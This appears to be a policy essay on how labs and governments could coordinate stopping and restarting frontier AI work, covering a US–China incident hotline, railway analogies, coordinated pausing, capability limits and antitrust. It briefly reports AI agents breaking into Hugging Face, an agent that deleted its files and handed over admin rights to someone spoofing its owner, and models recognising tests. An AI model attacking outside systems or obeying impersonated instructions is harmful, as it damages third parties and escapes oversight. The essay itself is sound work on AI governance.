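The United States and China have begun to set up a direct line for AI emergencies. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20, 2026, and left export controls on chips out of the talks. Six days later, both governments announced that they had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

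In November, Bessent said a new dialogue between the United States and China should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. But their leaders remained far apart on wider rules that month, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Amodei welcomed the hotline but wants the United States to keep its export controls on China.

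The hotline would be most useful if an AI agent escaped and attacked a target in the other country. Four days passed before OpenAI traced July's Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, China might have spent those days preparing to respond to what looked like an American attack. A quick call could prevent that, but only after OpenAI had found out what its agents had done and told the US government.

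It isn't clear when either country would have to call. As of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Lab A's announcement might not count as an incident, since nothing had gone wrong. State Y would also be unlikely to call State X to explain why its hackers were in the cooling system. Even if one country called, the other might not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary.

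A state could also try to convince its rivals that it would not use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest call this restraint and explain why it is difficult. A government that planned to dominate its rivals could make the same promise as a peaceful one, wait until it had the technology, and then break it. To deter this, the penalty would have to outweigh the gains from dominance, which could be enormous. Even a sincere government might change its mind once it had so much power, or be replaced by one that never meant to keep the promise.

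One way around this is to make the promise hard to break. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. Delaney points out that the models would also have to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule, and doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint on itself.

Weaker assurances might be enough to prevent an attack if a rival is unsure how serious the danger is. Suppose State Y sees a 50 percent chance that superintelligence could give any country total dominance, a 50 percent chance that State X will get it first, and a 50 percent chance that State X would then use it against State Y. The risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent. If State Y would attack only when the risk exceeded 10 percent, State X could prevent an attack with assurances that lowered State Y's last estimate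 from 50 to 30 percent, which would reduce the risk to 7.5 percent. State Y would also need to trust these assurances only until it expected to catch up.

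## Designs that let separate triggers work together

Most of the failures described so far have a remedy, but the remedies conflict with one another. For example, a rule that makes it easier to break a deadlock also makes it easier to restart too early. Railways have faced such tradeoffs since the nineteenth century, because stopping one train can endanger the train behind it.

### How a railway stops one train safely

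Railway signals normally let only one train at a time into each stretch of track. Perez describes the 1898 rules of London's Metropolitan Railway for a train that broke down where the signals could not warn the next one. The guard had to walk back at least three quarters of a mile, or to a signal box if one was nearer, and clip small explosive charges called detonators to the rail. The driver of the next train had to stop on hearing the bang and then go forward cautiously. If no further signal came, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal. Guards, drivers, gatekeepers and others likely to be near an obstruction all carried detonators, so any of them could stop a train.

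Walking at 3 miles an hour, the guard needed 15 minutes to cover three quarters of a mile, which a train going 45 miles an hour covers in one minute. Faster trains needed more room to stop, so guards had to walk further, and the method became impractical. Crews now warn signallers by radio or telephone, or clip a wire across both rails. The wire makes the signalling system register the track as occupied, so the signals behind the train change to danger without anyone having to decide.

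On current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes only if the train is at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at London's Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response. Nobody told them it had worked, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Ten years later, about 100 passengers got themselves off a train at Clapham Common in much the same way, again without being told that the alarm had worked.

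Much of this could carry over to AI. A lab that stops could warn the labs most likely to face the same danger, and the recipients could acknowledge the warning at once. A government that raises an alarm and gets no reply may act by itself, as the passengers did. But Lab A's problem may not exist in Lab B's model, whereas a blocked track endangers every train that reaches it. And if labs always had to stop when they got no reply, a secretive lab could keep its rivals stopped by never answering.

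An alarm that anyone can use is also open to misuse. One British train company recorded 219 malicious alarms in 2018. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. If labs ever let messages from other labs stop their work automatically, they would need a reliable way to verify the sender.

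### Eight design choices

| Design choice | Helps prevent | Can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions and tests | Gaps between rules | Common-cause errors |
| Graded responses | Large stops on weak evidence | Missed alarms, if nobody takes the last step |
| Independent confirmation | False alarms | Missed alarms |
| Separate levels for stopping and restarting | Endless switching | Long stops after a false alarm |
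| Time limits | Deadlock | Restarts before the danger has gone |
| Agreed order of restart | Deadlock and disputes over testers | Delays, if the first in line is slow |
| A named authority | Conflicting orders | Mistakes or abuse that affect everyone |
| Joint exercises | Surprises when rules combine | Leaks, and confusion with real alarms |

A shared definition helps only if people can measure whether an incident meets it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the EU's AI Act with EU rules for computer failures at banks. The AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health" without saying how a developer would measure seriousness. The banking rules give figures, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption. Two banks with the same failure should therefore classify it the same way, but if a figure is badly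 chosen, both will classify it wrongly.

Graded responses can match the size of a restriction to the strength of the evidence. The US road safety regulator's 2023 recall of two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature was a software update that added warnings and restrictions, so the cars stayed in use. An AI lab could likewise disable one tool or refuse one kind of request before withdrawing a model. However, a company may settle on a comfortable middle step and never go further.

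Asking for confirmation gives people a chance to explain an alarm away. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, operators saw high-pressure alarms and blamed a familiar drainage problem. The alarms were actually caused by a toxic chemical, which killed four workers. California's refinery rules are meant to limit this risk by letting any employee recommend a shutdown, though only the qualified operator in charge can order one. When a danger moves quickly, a lab can stop first and look for confirmation during the pause.

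Setting the restart level above the stop level makes measurement error less likely to repeatedly stop and restart work. Suppose a lab tests its monitoring system every month, the score has a typical error of 2 points, and the lab stops work if the score is below 90. If the system's true score is exactly 90 and the lab also restarts at 90, it will switch between stopped and running in about half of all months. If it restarts only at 95, a system that hasn't improved has a 0.6 percent chance of passing each month, so the switching almost ends. But a system with a true score of 93, which is good enough to run, would need about six months on average to pass after a false alarm.

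A time limit can end a stop or force someone to review it. The US Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue some emergency orders by itself for up to 60 days, which leaves time to go to court. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, it set no end date. Airlines could fly the plane again only after completing specified repairs, and that took 20 months. For AI, a limit that requires a new decision seems safer than one that restarts work by default, though the person deciding must then be available and willing to approve the restart.

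An agreed order matters most when stopped labs need the same testers. Suppose three labs need one, three and six weeks of testing from one team. The labs restart after an average of 5 weeks if the team works from the shortest test to the longest, compared with 8.3 weeks in the reverse order. Governments might still prefer to start with a model that protects hospitals, however long its test takes. They would also need a rule for skipping a lab that isn't ready.

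A named authority can settle such disputes, but other authorities may overrule it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the department had treated every rig as equally dangerous, but the department then issued a new order with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico during the halt, so lifting it didn't undo its effects.

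Exercises can find some of these conflicts early. North America's electricity companies have practised responding together to simulated attacks every two years since 2011, in an exercise called GridEx. Labs and governments could rehearse a month in which two labs stop and the usual testers are busy, and write down what each party is waiting for. They would have to keep the exercise completely separate from real systems, because the false nuclear alarm of 1979 came from test data on a live display.

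### Passing a warning on

Coordinated pausing, the 2023 scheme by Alaga and Schuett, is the proposal most like the guard's walk back along the track. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses the development and release of that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
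3. Other developers receive a warning and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates and studies the model and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume once they meet certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, or hire one auditor who tests all their models and tells everyone when one fails. A government could also require the scheme by law. A developer that refused to pause would face bad publicity in the voluntary version, perhaps a claim for breach of contract under an agreement, and penalties under a law.

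The scheme deliberately makes one lab's pause trigger pauses at others, so that one lab doesn't stop while another carries on with the same danger. But it also spreads false alarms, especially if a single auditor uses one faulty test. Alaga and Schuett would limit this harm by setting a very high threshold, though they don't propose one. They cite a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey question didn't cover pausing over a rival's model, which demands more of a lab.

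Gomez and colleagues offer eight criteria for deciding whether an incident in one country needs international coordination, an alert, or no international response. Some events count as urgent before anyone is hurt: help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a model, or a developer's loss of control over one. Similarly, the World Health Organization's rules require countries to report smallpox from the first case. Under California's law, by contrast, the theft of a model must be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

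In a trial on ten incidents, the criteria selected five for coordination and two for alerts, and discarded three. They handled a state-backed hacking campaign well but discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Because the designers chose the incidents themselves and used only ten, the trial can expose weaknesses in the criteria but can't show how often they would fail. The criteria could still help the new US–China channel, whose alert thresholds remain unclear. They lead to a message rather than requiring a lab to stop work, so a false alarm would do little harm, and no lab would have to wait for permission to restart.

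### A shared limit on capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on November 30, proposes that developers agree on limits in advance. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a measure for these thresholds earlier that month. Pretraining loss shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If the model assigned probabilities p₁ to p_N to the correct tokens, then

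loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

A lower loss means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a 50 percent probability would have a loss of 0.69. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

Loss per token is hard to compare across companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 91. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.51, and the second model looks far more advanced. Labs could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

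Other problems are harder to fix. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, so a lab could stay at the limit and keep making its model more capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could game the score, since a model that never used the letter Z would score terribly on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They think a limit would help alongside other measures. A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about than a safety case does.

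OpenAI has not settled who would run its proposed safety checks. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but hasn't specified the threshold or what would count as passing. The proposal also needs someone to review the evidence and someone with the power to require a pause. In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) concludes that in effect "there are no limits". That is too harsh, because the proposal is a first draft and offers a measurable signal, but it does not yet contain a complete tripwire.

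A treaty could instead define its limit in time, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did. That deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb, so that other countries could respond if it cheated. For AI, this "breakout time" would be how long a cheater needed to get from permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. Suppose it is 24 months, inspectors need 6 months to notice cheating, and governments need 6 more to respond. That leaves 12 months to spare. If a leaked training method doubled the cheater's speed, the breakout time would fall to 12 months, leaving no time to spare. The treaty's members would then have to reduce the number of chips anyone could hold or lower the limit on permitted models.

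This design would ease the pressure on states to attack early, because each would know that it had time to check. But it depends on forecasts of AI progress, which have been poor, and progress would be fastest in the last stage because AI would be helping with the research. If today's models already left too little time to check, governments might have to destroy some of them, and the leading country seems very unlikely to agree to that.

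### Slowing everyone by a fixed amount

Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power over the pace of development. Under the speed limit, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

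The wait avoids several of the failures that affect conditional rules. It doesn't depend on what a rival is doing, so one lab's wait can't set off another's, and because it ends automatically, two labs can't be left waiting for each other. But it ends whether or not the model is safe. Someone also has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and a lab in a hurry could avoid the wait by describing its progress as a series of small steps.

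Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and Anthropic's 14-day version by 37 days. The delays would be this short because labs could continue research with their previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they don't independently support each other.

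Anthropic's wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Critics such as Häggström want much more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near a cliff and thinks the driver should stop rather than slow down slightly.

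The AI Futures Project's own plans are stricter. Lifland and colleagues suggest that labs could be limited to doing AI research with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Alternatively, the government could require labs to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers, on top of the quarter for published safety work mentioned earlier, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Outside auditors would check these shares, and the government would adjust them as it measured capabilities. A lab's use of computing power is easier to check than its opinion of its own risks, so labs and auditors should have less to dispute.

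Lifland and colleagues' preferred long-term system would limit risk directly, with independent assessors judging each company. Their example limit is 1 percent existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would create a risk of 11.4 percent, and five such companies would together create a risk of 45 percent if their risks were independent. As with the German solar panels, somebody would have to set a total for the whole system and divide it among the companies. Lifland and colleagues also admit that a subjective risk limit offers less protection against a malicious or incompetent government.

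Lifland doubts any purely American plan can buy enough time, because he thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China. He thinks the two countries would therefore need a deal. Amodei puts less weight on such a deal, but he wants the US government to be able to block, through a well-defined process, releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. The order that shut down Fable 5 in June was issued without such a process.

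### Who could make a stop stick

Perez assumes that the responsible party may be unable or unwilling to stop. He would require everyone who controls part of an AI agent's activity, such as its developer or a cloud provider, to maintain the ability to halt that part. A public authority could order a stop at the infrastructure level, and regulators and independent evaluators would have a right to see the evidence. He also wants backup channels and plans for repairing damage if a stop fails.

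| Proposal | Who sets the signal | Who acts | Who may restart | If one party refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | The developer, then others with similar models | Developers that meet safety thresholds | Publicity, contract claims or legal penalties |
| International incident criteria | A common list | Governments that receive the alert | Nothing stops | Its incidents may stay hidden |
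| Shared limit on loss | Developers together | Each developer | Undecided | Undecided |
| Waiting period and power to block | Lawmakers and an agency | Labs, or the government in a block | The clock, or the government after a block | A US lab breaks the law; a foreign lab carries on |
| Limits on computing and newer models | The US government, with auditors | US labs | The government, by relaxing limits | The same |
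| Breakout time | A treaty authority | All members | The authority | Others respond before it succeeds |
| Legal duties to stop | Public authorities with access to evidence | Whoever controls each part | Undecided | The authority orders infrastructure companies to cut it off |

These proposals differ more clearly in the last column than in their technical details. The voluntary ones work best among labs that already want to be careful. Perez's infrastructure power could work against an unwilling company, but a government can give orders only to cloud providers within its reach, and shutting one down may also cut off customers who have done nothing wrong.

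### Common rules or different ones

Several of these proposals would have every lab use the same test. To see the benefits and drawbacks, suppose three labs have models that pose the same danger. Suppose also that each test has the same invented error rates as before, a 20 percent chance of missing the danger and a 2 percent chance per year of a false alarm, and that different tests err independently.

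| | All three labs miss the danger | Some stop and others carry on | False alarm somewhere each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common test | 20% | 0% | 2%, and all three stop |
| A different test at each lab | 0.8% | 48% | 5.9% |
| The common test plus each lab's own | 0.16% | 9.6% | 7.8% |

When all the labs use the same test, they never disagree, but one time in five they all miss the danger. If each lab uses a different test, at least one almost always detects the danger, but nearly half the time another lab continues anyway. Using a shared test alongside each lab's own reduces both problems but causes more false alarms. The benefit depends on the labs' own tests being truly different, which they won't be if a model can recognise all of them.

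Harmonised rules make most sense where the harm comes from differences between the rules. If every lab faces the same limit, none gains by moving to a weaker jurisdiction, and each knows roughly what its rivals must do. OpenAI makes this argument for its own proposal. Even labs that kept their own tests would benefit from common definitions of "stopped" and "restarted", which carry little risk of making every lab miss the same danger.

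The 737 MAX is the best case for letting regulators act independently. China grounded the plane on March 11, 2019, and Europe's regulator did so on March 12. The US regulator, which had originally approved the plane, acted on March 13, last among the world's main aviation authorities. If the others had had to wait for the American decision, more passengers would have flown in a dangerous aircraft. Independence also made the plane's return to service less orderly. American regulators cleared it in November 2020 and Europe's in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

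*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that a US federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. This resembles the bottom row of the table. Labs would have to obey several sets of rules and would probably make more unnecessary stops, but one mistaken federal standard would not leave every state unprotected.

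People disagree in a similar way about whether to keep a person in the decision. Human judgment adds diversity, and in the nuclear false alarms it caught errors that the machines had let through. But people also fail to act. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable approach and try the landing again, and according to Perez they do so only about 3 percent of the time. An AI lab's staff could be just as reluctant to interrupt an expensive training run.

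Whether a trigger should act automatically or wait for a person probably depends on how much it would stop. A mistake is tolerable when the trigger ends one agent's task, because someone can restart the task in minutes, but not when it halts a company or launches an attack on another country's data centre. Chemical plants combine the two approaches by having operators respond to alarms and an automatic system bring the plant to a safe state if they don't act in time. Attackers can still target the automatic system's software. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi plant found malware designed to reprogram its safety controllers.

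### Competition law and secrecy

Labs may need legal permission before they can agree to any of these designs. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint pause is an agreement to hold back products. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A safety pause has a better purpose, but the case shows that a technical agreement between rivals can be illegal.

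The legal risk varies among the four versions of coordinated pausing. It is greatest for developers that sign an agreement with one another. A developer that pauses by its own choice has made no such agreement. Alaga and Schuett suggest that sending warnings through a third party could avoid some of the risk. A law requiring the pause would reduce it further, because the labs would be obeying the government rather than coordinating among themselves. Kaplan describes limits on loss that each lab could adopt individually, which may be safer legally but gives a lab less assurance that its rivals will do the same.

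In 2015, Congress passed a law that protected companies from antitrust liability when they exchanged information about cyber threats, and set it to expire after ten years. The exemption Amodei wants for AI safety would have to be broader, because labs would also be agreeing on what to do. A broader exemption would make it easier for a few large companies to agree on release dates that suit them and present the agreement as a safety measure. Government observers and a published list of permitted topics would reduce that risk.

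Labs have reasons to say little even when they are permitted to share information. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing OpenAI's loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". About two weeks later, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in return. This is a rare case of one lab's openness leading to another's, though past scores are much less sensitive than information about a newly discovered danger.

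A warning about a dangerous capability can also help spread it. If Lab A announces that a certain training method produced a model able to design new pathogens, its rivals learn both that they should be careful and that the method works. A useful warning could leave out the method but give the type of danger, the test that triggered the warning, whether the lab had found the danger or merely failed to rule it out, and what would have to happen before work resumed. Other labs could then run the same test on their own models.

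Evaluators who work inside several labs could pass on some of what the labs won't tell each other. For example, they might notice that two companies were each waiting for the other to restart, and say so without revealing why either had stopped. Amodei's plan would give evaluators roughly the access that employees have, but labs would insist on strict confidentiality because of it. Neither Chinese nor American labs are likely to give such access to evaluators from the other country, so warnings between the two countries would still have to go through their governments.
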